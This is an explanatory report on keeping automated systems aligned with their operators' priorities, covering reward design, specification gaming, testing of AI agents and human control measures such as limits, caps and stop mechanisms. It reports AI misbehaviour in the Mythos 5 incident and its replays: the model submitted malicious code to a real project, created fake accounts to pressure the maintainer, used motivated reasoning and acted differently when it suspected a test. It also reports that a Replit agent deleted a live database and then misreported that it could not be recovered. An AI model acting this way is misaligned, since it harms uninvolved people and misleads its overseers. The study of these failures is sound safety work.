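The nuisance test used position reports from 8,241 real Cessna 172 flights in early 2021 to calculate when the system would have taken control. About 34% of the flights would have had at least one activation, and the average was two per flying hour. None of these flights had crashed into the ground. Many activations would have come near runways, while pilots were practising landing and taking off again.

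The software already had zones around runways where it would not act. In one month's data, switching off those zones raised the share of flights with an activation from 34% to 60%. Larger zones would lower the share below 34%, but the software would not protect aircraft inside them.

The 34% is an estimate, because Hook and colleagues had to calculate bank angles from the position reports and had no wind data. Some activations were also reasonable, such as those during practice emergency landings away from a runway. But even if half of the activations were errors or justified, a pilot who flew 100 hours a year would face about 100 needless takeovers and might never need a real one, which is how people learn to switch a system off.

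LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, report better results with NASA's software in a real light aircraft, where it interfered little over 53 test flights totaling 61.3 hours. At Hook and colleagues' average rate, those flights would have had about 120 activations. The difference may come from different software versions, or from comparing a small test campaign with thousands of ordinary flights that included a lot of landing practice.

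LeClair and colleagues adopt the same order of safety, nuisance and protection for certifying these systems. Hook and colleagues found that the version they tested leaned towards high protection and high nuisance, nearly the reverse of that order. In most of its simulated activations, the aircraft cleared the terrain by more than the required 50 feet, so the system had probably acted earlier than necessary. Ranking the aims correctly did not guarantee that the thresholds would reflect the ranking.

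### Adjusting a network defender while it runs

Auto GCAS's priorities stay the same from flight to flight, but a network's owners may change theirs during an attack. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, studied how to change a defence program's priorities without retraining it. Their method, from Kitware, rates each possible action by its distance from a target, as the company's triage systems do.

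The researchers used a simulated network in which an attacker and a defender each take one action per step. They trained the defender to maximise a reward that has a maximum of zero and penalises compromised machines, successful attacks and the disruption from restoring a machine to its original state. They then added database, login and front-end servers that the reward ignored. Protecting confidentiality meant defending the database and login servers, protecting integrity meant defending the login and front-end servers, and protecting availability meant defending all three.

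The trained defender has a *reward policy*, which gives each action a probability. The researchers built a separate *alignment policy* that favours actions protecting the chosen servers. The system then mixes them:

policy = (1 − *a*) × reward policy + *a* × alignment policy

Suppose the reward policy would restore an ordinary server with 80% probability and the database with 10%, while the alignment policy would restore them with 20% and 60%. Setting *a* to 0.5 makes the probabilities 50% and 35%, and raising it to 0.75 makes them 35% and 47.5%. An operator can change *a* during an attack.

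The mixture is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide which policy to follow. This involves no search for an action that serves both aims, so it resembles alternating between responses A and B more than choosing C.

The researchers compared this with retraining the defender and giving it a bonus for protecting the chosen servers. They also tested a switching version, which sets *a* to 1 whenever it detects that an attacker has hit one of those servers and to 0 otherwise. The table gives results for protecting all three servers from an attacker who wanders through the network looking for them. "Aligned" is the share of steps on which the defender's action served the chosen priority, and "damage" is a combined score for harm to the three servers. The simulations of the larger network ran longer, so the rewards for the two sizes are not directly comparable.

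| Defender | Aligned, 16 machines | Reward | Damage | Aligned, 61 machines | Reward | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0% | −3,199 | 0.61 | 0% | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| Reward policy only | 0% | −588 | 0.61 | 0% | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| Mixed, *a* = 0.5 | 53% | −1,947 | 0.15 | 51% | −17,833 | 0.14 |
| Alignment policy only | 100% | −5,492 | 0.09 | 100% | −47,764 | 0.08 |
| Switching | 52% | −1,842 | 0.08 | 52% | −17,074 | 0.08 |
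| Retrained, largest bonus | 89% | −1,146 | 0.01 | 0% | −2,938 | 0.61 |

On the small network, retraining clearly won, with the least damage and a much better reward than the other ways of protecting the servers. On the largest network, the retrained defender gave the three servers no protection at all. Its alignment score fell for every priority as the network grew:

| Priority | 16 machines | 31 | 46 | 61 |
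|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 90% | 72% | 55% | 6% |
| Integrity | 94% | 89% | 74% | 21% |
| Availability | 89% | 87% | 6% | 0% |

Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare or too diluted for the defender to learn from, but did not test this. A larger bonus or different training settings might have worked better.

The mixed defender's steady alignment scores are not very impressive, because a defender that follows the alignment policy half the time will take aligned actions about half the time on a network of any size. The damage scores are better evidence, and they are less clear-cut. When confidentiality was the priority on the largest network, the retrained defender had an alignment score of only 6%, but its damage score was 0.35, close to the switching version's 0.32.

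Adjusting the defender during operation also lowered its reward. On the largest network, the mixed and switching versions kept damage to the three servers low, but their rewards were far worse than that of a defender that only monitored and took no action. The loss of reward depended on the attacker. Against one that knew the network and targeted the three servers directly, switching cut the damage from 0.69 to 0.14, while the reward worsened only from −1,015 to −1,318.

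### Where alignment gets expensive

Most of the loss in reward comes from raising *a* all the way to 1. With confidentiality as the priority on the small network, raising *a* from 0 to 0.5 lowered the reward by about 400 points and cut the damage from 0.61 to 0.29. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the reward by another 2,700 points and cut the damage only to 0.27. The researchers estimated that the loss starts to rise steeply at an *a* of about 0.75 to 0.79 against the wandering attacker, and 0.65 to 0.77 against one that ignored the three servers. The paper's discussion describes this difference the other way round, so the overall range of 0.65 to 0.79 is a better guide than the comparison between attackers.

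Switching should avoid much of the alignment policy's downside by using it only when it matters. In practice, its alignment score and reward against the wandering attacker hardly differed from those of the constant half-and-half mixture, although it reduced the damage further when all three servers were the priority. Its main weakness is that the defender changes its priorities only after noticing a compromised server, one step after the compromise. That delay may be acceptable for a server that staff can restore, but not for patient records. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest switching at early signs of an attack instead, which would bring back the problem of false alarms.

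The study shows how to apply priorities, but the researchers took the priorities themselves from earlier work without asking network operators. The damage score gives confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and integrity and availability 0.2 each. These weights affect which defender looks good. On the small network, the switching version cut the damage score from 0.61 to 0.28 when it protected confidentiality, but only to 0.54 when it protected integrity, partly because integrity has a third of the weight.

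The head of IT also could not enter her trade-off weights as *a*, because *a* sets how often the alignment policy chooses the action. A value of 0.75 means that it chooses three times out of four, not that confidentiality matters three times as much as everything else. To find her setting, the designers would have to simulate several values of *a* and ask her to compare the results, as they did with whole years of breaches and outages.

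### Training a policy for every set of weights

O'Driscoll and colleagues had earlier used a different method in a modified version of the same simulated network. They objected that the usual weighted sum fixes the trade-off before training, so the user cannot change it afterward. They trained 11 separate policies for a defender that had to balance security against ordinary users' access to services, moving the weight from security to access in steps of 0.1.

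The results also showed that, beyond some point, giving access more weight improved it little and made security much worse. Raising the weight on access from 0 to 0.6 roughly doubled the access score, from 2,360 to 4,817, and increased the security penalty from 687 to 1,159. Raising the weight to 1 increased the access score only to 5,498, but increased the penalty to 4,577. Chebyshev scaling made some policies slightly better, but more of them clustered at the extremes.

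A user can switch between trained policies in the middle of an attack, and the defender's behaviour changed when the researchers did this. The drawback is that each combination of weights needs its own policy. Each policy took about four hours to train, so all 11 took roughly two days. With weights varied in the same steps, three objectives would need 66 policies, or 11 days of training, and four would need 286.

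The researchers therefore also trained a single model, for 48 hours, that was meant to produce any requested balance between priorities. Its results were typically much the same for all 11 targets they gave it. Chance played a large part in the simulation, and this kind of model cannot distinguish good decisions from lucky ones. An operator who raised the priority of patient records during an attack could change almost nothing. The researchers also briefly tried a method that learns a strict priority order, but it was slow and had not matched the weighted policies when the paper went to press.

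The hospital's program avoids this difficulty because it keeps *B* separate from everything it has to learn. If the head of IT changes *B* from 1,000 to 1,500, the threshold for a 20-minute outage drops from 2% to 1.3% at the next alarm. This works because the program makes one simple choice at a time. A defender that has to plan many moves against an attacker who responds to them usually has to learn its policy, which makes its priorities much harder to change.

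## Checking that the system does what people asked for

A learned policy is also hard to check. The head of IT can read a 2% threshold and decide whether she agrees with it, but nobody can read a trained defender that way. The designers have to work out from its score and behaviour whether it does what she wanted.

A system can earn a high score without doing what its user wanted. Researchers call this *specification gaming* when the system exploits a loophole in the task it was given. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, attributes it to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, whose job is to find behaviour that scores well. A better algorithm may therefore find the loophole sooner.

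### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Sometimes the score leaves out an attribute. Suppose the hospital's program counts minutes of outage but not the number of outages. It could then replace one 20-minute outage with twenty one-minute outages without changing its score. If nurses need five minutes to log back in after each outage, the ward loses 25 minutes to the single outage and 120 minutes to the twenty short ones.

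Instructions to an AI agent can have the same kind of gap. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several agents hacking exercises. According to Cyber Daily, the testers did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system) because they thought models already trained to behave well did not need to be told. One agent then tried to manipulate a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise.

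Designers can also score a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this can do with a three-state example. At each step, a system waiting in an ordinary state has a small chance of moving to a preparatory state, where it loses 1 point. It then reaches a goal worth many points and goes back to waiting. If the chance of moving on is 1% and the goal is worth 100 points, a system that always heads for the goal averages about 0.97 points a step.

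Suppose the designers want to encourage progress, so they give the preparatory state 5 points instead of −1. Under the new score, heading for the goal averages about 1.03 points a step, because the system still spends nearly all its time waiting. Staying in the preparatory state earns 5 points a step, so the policy with the best score stays there forever. Under the original score, that policy loses a point on every step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any score above 0.99 points for the preparatory state would have the same effect.

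The example is so sensitive because the system can rarely reach the goal but can repeat the means any number of times. A defence program that earned a point for every infected file it removed could have a similar problem, since it would earn more by leaving open the security hole that let the files in.

Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state example, but they also describe an agent that got stuck this way in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, but the agent, trained on a reward function learned from people, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. People often prefer a recording that ends in a promising position, as with the vehicle that took two steps towards its goal. Software that treats this preference as a liking for the position itself can reward a means as if it were an end, even if the designer never chose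 that.

### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with training in the field, most of them graduate students, try to write a reward function for a very simple task.

An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had to assign points to four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

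One participant gave these −1, 0.3, −0.35 and 1 point respectively. These values look reasonable as a ranking of how pleasant each condition is, but they give an agent the most reward for staying at the water and drinking, which earns 0.3 points on most steps, so it never eats. Most participants (83%) judged how good each condition was in itself, while only 30% mentioned how points add up over time.

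Other reward functions failed when the layout changed. With the food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 led to the intended behaviour, but with them in opposite corners only 14 did. In the smaller of the two grids Booth and colleagues used, the distance between food and water ranged from three steps to nine. An agent that has just drunk has about a 73% chance of walking three steps without getting thirsty, but only a 39% chance of walking nine. A reward function can therefore make the short trip worthwhile but not the long one. One participant remarked that giving points for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 points for it. That function worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

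Booth and colleagues also found reward functions that worked well with one learning algorithm but not another. They trained agents with several standard algorithms and counted the steps without hunger over 5,000 practice runs, out of a possible million. With one reward function, agents averaged 232,055 such steps using an algorithm called DDQN and 107 using another called A2C. They chose this case because the gap was so large. It shrank in 30 further trials, but the ranges they give are centred on about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

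Changing one setting of a single algorithm could change which reward functions worked best. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did under two different settings, and the correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.12. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had rejected one that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms.

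This was one toy task, and the participants had an hour. But they knew exactly what the agent was supposed to achieve, and the designers of a hospital's defence program often won't know that.

### Comparing two rankings

Designers can catch some of these mistakes before training by asking people to rank a few sample behaviours and comparing that ranking with the reward function's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four things a self-driving car might do.

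| Behaviour | Average reward | Rank by reward | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drives safely 90% of the time, crashes 10% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The second behaviour averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather leave the car where it is. Four behaviours make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them and disagree on one. The score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. It would be 1 if they agreed on every pair and −1 if they disagreed on every pair.

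The disputed pair also shows the designers what to change. The safe drives contribute 9 points to the average, so a 10% chance of a crash is worse than staying parked only if the penalty for a crash is more than 90 points. The designers had set it at 50. They would have missed this if they had left out the second behaviour, because the two rankings agree on the other three. If a system will have to take risks, some of the sampled behaviours should involve risk.

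Muslimani and colleagues call the score the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC), a trajectory being one recorded run of a system. Its full definition allows for ties:

TAC = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

*P* is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X* is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and *Y* is the number tied only in the people's ranking. If the reward function deducted exactly 90 points for a crash, the risky car and the parked car would tie in its ranking. *P* would be 5, *X* would be 1, and *Q* and *Y* would be zero, giving 5 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.91. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, which statisticians have used since 1945. When a behaviour involves chance, as the second one does, the designers use its average reward.

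People don't have to compare every pair, and nobody needs to know the "true" reward function. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the score. Neither does one useful kind of bonus, which adds reward when the system enters a promising state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. With this bonus, an agent climbing a ladder gains nothing by staying on the top rung, so designers can reward progress without making it a goal in itself. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the bonus is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the behaviours in each pair have the same starting conditions. At the hospital, the designers should therefore not compare a run that begins with an intruder already inside the network with one that begins with a clean network.

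A reward function that ranked staying parked above driving safely, and got everything else right, would also score 0.67, but a car trained on it would stay parked. The designers need to check which pairs the reward function ranks differently from people, as well as how many.

The sampled behaviours also need to be varied. If they all come from easy situations, the score can't reveal a fault that appears only in hard ones. Muslimani and colleagues collected their samples from partly trained agents with different reward functions. In the food-and-water task, scores based on 12 behaviours closely tracked scores based on 1,200, although a hospital network would probably need more than 12.

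### Does the score help designers?

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water task, trying to match an expert's ranking of 12 behaviours. Each worked under three conditions.

| What participants saw | Chose the better reward function | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
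| Also the TAC | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Also the TAC and a chart of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant, but the time saved was not. The times also exclude the work of producing the expert's ranking. Three participants made no mistakes even without the score.

The result is close to a best case because Muslimani and colleagues did not use a human expert. They generated the ranking from the task's true measure of success, then used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. They warn that the score may mislead designers if a real expert is mistaken or inconsistent.

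The second study used a human expert and a harder task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 other practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. The expert, one of the researchers, had compared 148 pairs of recordings, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Everyone could see how their weights scored both recordings in each pair, and six participants also saw the TAC, updated after every change to the weights.

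Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group that saw the TAC and 20% of the time in the group that didn't. Muslimani and colleagues report that the difference is significant, but with so few people the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the real benefit could be much smaller. People who saw the TAC rated their workload 30% lower, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't see it.

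The researchers therefore wrote software that finds the weights by maximising a smoothed version of the TAC, and it matched or beat the usual learning method in three simulated tasks. A designer who trains on the TAC this way can't check the result against the same comparisons, and should hold back some of the expert's answers for that.

### Testing the trained policy

A TAC of 1 means the reward function puts the sampled behaviours in the right order. Training could still fail, as it did for Mujtaba and colleagues' retrained defender on the largest network, or produce a high-scoring behaviour that nobody thought to sample. So designers also have to test the policy, first in simulation.

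Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% sure that its program breaks a hard limit in fewer than one alarm in 1,000. The designers would need to run about 3,000 simulated alarms without a violation, because a program that broke the limit in one alarm in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 alarms without breaking it (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

Even then, the program could pass without being tested on the case the head of IT cares about most. If only one alarm in 10,000 concerns the theatre server during surgery, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 randomly generated alarms would include no such case.

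The designers should write test cases for rare situations and run each one many times with small variations. At the hospital, these could include an alarm on the theatre server in the middle of an operation, two servers under attack at once, and an attacker who does something that never occurred in training. It would help if someone other than the person who tuned the reward function wrote these cases. If the designers fix the program after each failure, they will need new cases for the final test, because the program may suit only the old ones.

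Testers should report the rare cases separately from ordinary traffic, much as Hook and colleagues measured crashes avoided and needless takeovers in separate tests. A program could isolate the operating-theatre server during every operation and still have an excellent average. None of these tests can show how the program would handle an attack that the simulator cannot produce.

### When an AI agent says the right thing

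The hospital usually can't inspect a reward function for an agent built on a language model. The head of IT can ask the agent whether it would prioritize patient records over the wards' convenience, but its answers may predict its actions poorly, just as what people say can poorly predict what they choose.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 language models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They ranked the values for each model in two ways, by its answers to abstract questions about which of two values matters more and by its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. They then measured how well the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 to 1.

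The result depended heavily on which answers the models were allowed to give. When they had to pick a side every time, the match varied widely. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the match generally improved, and for one large model it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When they could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the match fell to around zero or below for many models.

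This is probably because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. Dropping them from the abstract questions left only the firm preferences. In the dilemmas, some models gave so many neutral answers that the remaining choices were too few to show much about their priorities. A supplier could accurately report either a weak or a strong match for the same model, so a hospital that receives such a figure should ask how the supplier calculated it.

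The "revealed" preferences in this study were only what the models said they would do. Mahajan and colleagues also tried giving each model its own ranking as a standing instruction before the dilemmas. This did not reliably improve the match, and made it worse for the Claude models. Earlier work they cite found bigger gains with three values than with six. If the head of IT writes the hospital's priorities into an agent's instructions, she should keep the list short and check whether it changes the agent's behavior.

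### Replaying an attack

AISI's July 2026 incident is better evidence, because the models had tools and used them. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Cyber Daily reports that the testers set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution. Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the attack failed.

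AISI announced the results of its replays in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The researchers started with the summary of earlier work from which the model would continue just before the attack. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet, or asked it whether an attack would do harm.

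After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked as often as before, including in every replay with all 16 additions. Including a section in the summary with an order not to attack had a much larger effect, reducing attacks to 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an order would normally come in the user's instructions, where it might work better.

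Six of the seven models the researchers tested often attacked in situations where the models themselves said attacking would cause harm. As in the study by Mahajan and colleagues, the wording mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

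The written reasoning suggests how a model can give the right answer and then act against it. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons. For example, it took a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards finishing the task too strongly, but they had little information about the training. Anthropic had already found biased reasoning when it analyzed separate incidents involving its models.

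The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% or fewer. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often the models would do this in real work. GPT-6 Astra described the results from its tools as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might behave differently when it treats them as real. The newer Anthropic models identified the exercises as possible tests of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5 did, which could partly explain their lower rates. All the exercises involved hacking, so they don't show how the models would behave in other jobs.

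The replays give the hospital a reason to test an agent in a realistic copy of its network and count how often it breaks the rules. Some of the tasks should be impossible to finish within the rules, because that is when an agent is most likely to break them. The replays also suggest that the agent needs an explicit prohibition, because giving it facts from which it could have inferred one had no effect. A prohibition is not enough to protect the theatre server if an agent ignores it 3 times in 25. The designers should also remove the agent's permission to isolate that server during surgery, so that the command fails whatever the agent has concluded.

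| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The score is high, but people dislike the result | The score leaves out an attribute | Ask the people affected what is wrong, add the attribute and compare the rankings again |
| The system repeats an early step and never finishes | The score treats a means as an end | Reward the result alone, or use a bonus that the system loses when it leaves the promising state |
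| Performance collapses after a change of algorithm or settings | The designers tuned the reward function to one training method | Test it with several methods, using a separate measure of success |
| The system works in familiar situations and fails in new ones | The samples or the training were too narrow | Add hard and rare situations to both |
| The reward function ranks a gamble above a safe option that people prefer | The penalty for a rare harm is too small | Include gambles in the ranking and raise the penalty until the order matches |
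| The TAC is high, but the trained system behaves badly | Training failed, or the system found a behaviour that nobody had ranked | Test the policy itself and add the new behaviour to the samples |
| An agent describes the right priorities and acts on others | The questions tested its answers, not its actions | Watch it work on simulated tasks with realistic tools |
| An agent finds reasons why a limit does not apply | Its training may favour finishing the task | State the limit explicitly and block the action outside the agent |
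| An agent behaves well when it suspects a test | It may be responding to the test | Make the tests more realistic and give good results less weight |

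## Keeping human control real while the system runs

Removing the agent's permission to isolate the theatre server works because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The hospital needs more controls of that kind for alarms that come too fast for anyone to review. The hospital can limit where and how the agent acts, decide what happens when nobody answers a request, cap how much the agent does before it pauses, and give staff a way to stop it in time.

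### Limits that hold whatever the program decides

*Operating limits* restrict where, for how long, on what targets and in what ways a system may act alone. The hospital might let its program isolate any of 40 listed servers for up to 30 minutes at a time, but not delete anything or act on machines outside the hospital. If access permissions enforce these limits, the program cannot erase a record or cut off another hospital, however bad its decisions are.

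Written instructions don't guarantee that a system will stay within its limits. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) describe how a Replit coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that nobody could recover it. They call permissions and separate environments the first line of defence.

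Limits sometimes rule out the best action. If an intruder comes in through a supplier's computer, for example, the program can't disconnect that computer. Limits also go out of date when staff install a server and forget to list it. And two permitted actions can do harm together, such as isolating the drug-chart server and its backup in the same minute.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives a theoretical reason to accept these drawbacks. It proves that a person should hand over every possible decision only if, knowing the system's beliefs and values, she would rank the available actions almost exactly as the system does. If they disagree about even one pair of actions, she could face a situation where those are the only two options, and she would do better to choose for herself. She can delegate a narrower set of decisions despite much more disagreement. For example,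 a program that undervalues the theatre server can still be worth using for the payroll server if it cannot affect the theatre server.

The same argument is a reason to be cautious about widening the limits later. A system with more reach gets into situations the person would never have faced, so a good record within the old limits is weak evidence of how it will do outside them.

### When nobody answers

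A system that asks for approval needs a rule for what to do when nobody replies. If an agent asks to delete old patient records and gets no reply by evening, it should keep them. With this *safe default*, a missed message only delays the deletion. During a suspected intrusion, however, doing nothing is safe only if the alarm is false, and an attacker who knows the system will wait for a reply can strike when the analyst is likely to be asleep.

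Some tasks have a safe default at the start but not in the middle. An agent that stops after moving six of a database's ten tables may leave both the old version and the new one unusable. Software engineers can often avoid this by making the change all-or-nothing, so that an interruption restores the old version.

A self-driving car can't always stop safely to wait for human approval. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) describe a car that has to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Behind the obstacle, it can wait for permission as long as necessary. Once it has pulled out, another car may close the gap behind it, and stopping to wait is no longer safe. Basich and colleagues therefore require approval before the car enters the lane and, after that, supervision by a person who can take over.

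Designers can apply the same idea elsewhere by finding the last moment at which doing nothing is still safe and having the system request approval then. Two aircraft on a collision course have already passed that moment, because they will crash if they keep flying straight.

### A cap and a stop

Suppose a fault makes the hospital's program treat every server as infected and isolate one every two seconds. If an analyst takes a minute to notice and stop it, 30 servers will be offline. A cap of three isolations an hour would keep 27 of them running, even if the analyst took up to an hour to react.

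The US trading firm Knight Capital lacked an effective cap in August 2012, when faulty software sent more than four million orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against it, Knight had set limits on the capital it would risk but had not linked them to any control that would automatically block orders. Staff who tried to fix the fault increased the losses by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

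A cap would also stop the program partway through a real attack on ten servers. An attacker could exploit the cap by setting off three false alarms on unimportant servers, then going for the patient records once the program has paused. The hospital could keep a separate allowance for the most important servers and call in a second analyst when the program reaches its cap. The hospital still has to decide in advance whether the program waits or carries on if nobody comes.

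Where the designers can estimate harm, a cap on harm is better than a cap on the number of actions, which would allow an agent to leak the whole patient database because that is one action. An outage during the morning drug round counts triple, so isolating the drug-chart server for 20 minutes then should use up 60 minutes of the allowance. The cap also has to cover all copies of an agent together, because 50 agents that may each delete 200 files can delete 10,000 between them.

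Stopping a program does not undo the actions it has already taken. In the earlier example, the analyst's veto took 11 seconds to arrive, and a program that acts every two seconds takes five more actions in that time. The cap should therefore be small enough that the hospital can tolerate whatever the program does before a stop arrives.

A stop can fail because the program might isolate the server that carries the stop signal. The hospital could use a separate connection, or make the program's authority expire every ten minutes unless renewed, so that a lost connection halts the program. With expiring authority, however, an intruder could switch off the defence by cutting the connection. Organisations can also discourage people from using a stop that works. Crick (2026), a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, says in the blog post *Human rights in the loop* that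 an override gives little assurance if people understand it poorly, the organisation discourages its use, or there is no time to use it.

### Systems that ask for help less often

Limits that are right at launch may be too tight a year later. Basich and colleagues designed a system that learns how much supervision it needs in each kind of situation. It has four levels of autonomy: a person does the task, the system acts with a person's approval, it acts while a person can veto, or it acts alone.

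The designers set which levels of autonomy the system may use in each situation. Basich and colleagues recommend tight limits where a failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones on a quiet highway. The system predicts how often the person would approve, refuse or override an action, and picks the permitted level it expects to work best, taking into account the demands on the person's time. If it has reason to think a forbidden level would work better, it has to ask a person before trying it.

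In one simulation, a delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors on a university campus. In its first run, it asked for approval on 46% of its actions. By run 150, it performed 87.5% of its actions alone and handed the rest to a person. Learning this took about 275 responses from the simulated person, most of them early on. The simulated car learned to pass its obstacle without supervision after fewer than 60 responses.

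Basich and colleagues prove that the system will eventually find the most efficient level of autonomy that the person allows, if it keeps encountering each situation and the person responds consistently. But they define "competence" by those responses, so a system can be no more competent, in this sense, than its supervisor believes it to be. A supervisor who understands its abilities poorly will hold it back.

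The definition is at least as troubling when people approve nearly everything, as the coding-agent users did, because the system would then estimate that it rarely needs help. Requiring approval before the system tries a higher level would not prevent this, because the same tired people answer those requests. At the hospital, someone other than the analyst on duty should approve changes to the limits, and should review the results of past actions as well as the approvals.

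### Deciding who gets the operator's attention

One person can often supervise several machines if only one needs help at a time, but with 12 she may be unable to tell which one needs it. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) recorded which robot people chose to steer when managing four simulated robots, then used those choices to direct their attention when they managed 12.

The method gives each robot a score for how much it needs help, and extends the earlier formula for pairwise comparisons to any number of robots:

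P(robot *i* chosen) = exp(score of *i*) / sum of exp(score) over all robots

With scores of 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The software infers the scores from people's choices. It treats each choice as a comparison, so a robot that someone passed over may still have needed help, but less urgently than the one they picked. This method agreed with a simulated user's true first choice 79% of the time, compared with 32% for a simpler method that treated every robot passed over as not needing help.

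In a study by Swamy and colleagues with 12 people, teams did significantly better when the software switched the person from robot to robot than when people chose for themselves. Participants also found the job easier with automatic switching, rating its ease 4.5 out of 7 instead of 2.9. In an earlier trial, the software only highlighted the robot it recommended, but people found this confusing and preferred automatic switching. The researchers also tried the method with real robots, but with at most three robots and only one user, who was one of the researchers.

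The hospital's analyst has a similar problem, since she can review 30 alerts an hour and 40 arrive when it's busy. Software could learn her priorities during quiet hours and use them to score alerts during busy ones. It would then decide which ten alerts she doesn't see, and it would overlook the same things she does. If the theatre server raised no alarms while the software was learning, its score for one would be a guess. The hospital could send her a few randomly chosen low-scoring alerts to check what the software is missing.

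### When to take the work back

A person supervising one long task instead has to decide when to stop trusting the system and do the work herself. Yan and colleagues built a model of this decision around the idea that errors cluster. For example, an agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result can lead to another mistake.

Suppose an agent normally makes one error every two hours, but each error raises the rate by two per hour, and that increase halves every 15 minutes. Right after an error, the rate is 2.5 an hour, or one every 24 minutes. If an hour passes without another error, the rate falls to about 0.6 an hour, nearly back to normal. A supervisor who believed this would check closely after an error and relax as time passed.

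Yan and colleagues found some support for this in records of real agents. In two datasets, models that accounted for earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that didn't. They call the analysis exploratory. One test set had only 52 errors, and the researchers' labels for them were provisional.

The rest of the study is a simulation in which a learning program controls when to switch between an AI working alone and a person working with AI help, and how carefully the person checks. Yan and colleagues assume that checking makes errors less likely to lead to further errors, and that the supervisor sees every error immediately. If the supervisor learns of errors late, the errors may pile up before she takes over. They acknowledge that this could make steady supervision more valuable than the simulation suggests.

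In the model, a handover also takes an unpredictable amount of time. If the average wait is five minutes, the person has only an 18% chance of having control within the first minute. The model describes how to divide work over a long project but doesn't help in an emergency, so the hospital still needs the stop for emergencies.

The table gives each approach's score, which combines project quality with penalties for risk, work and handovers. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

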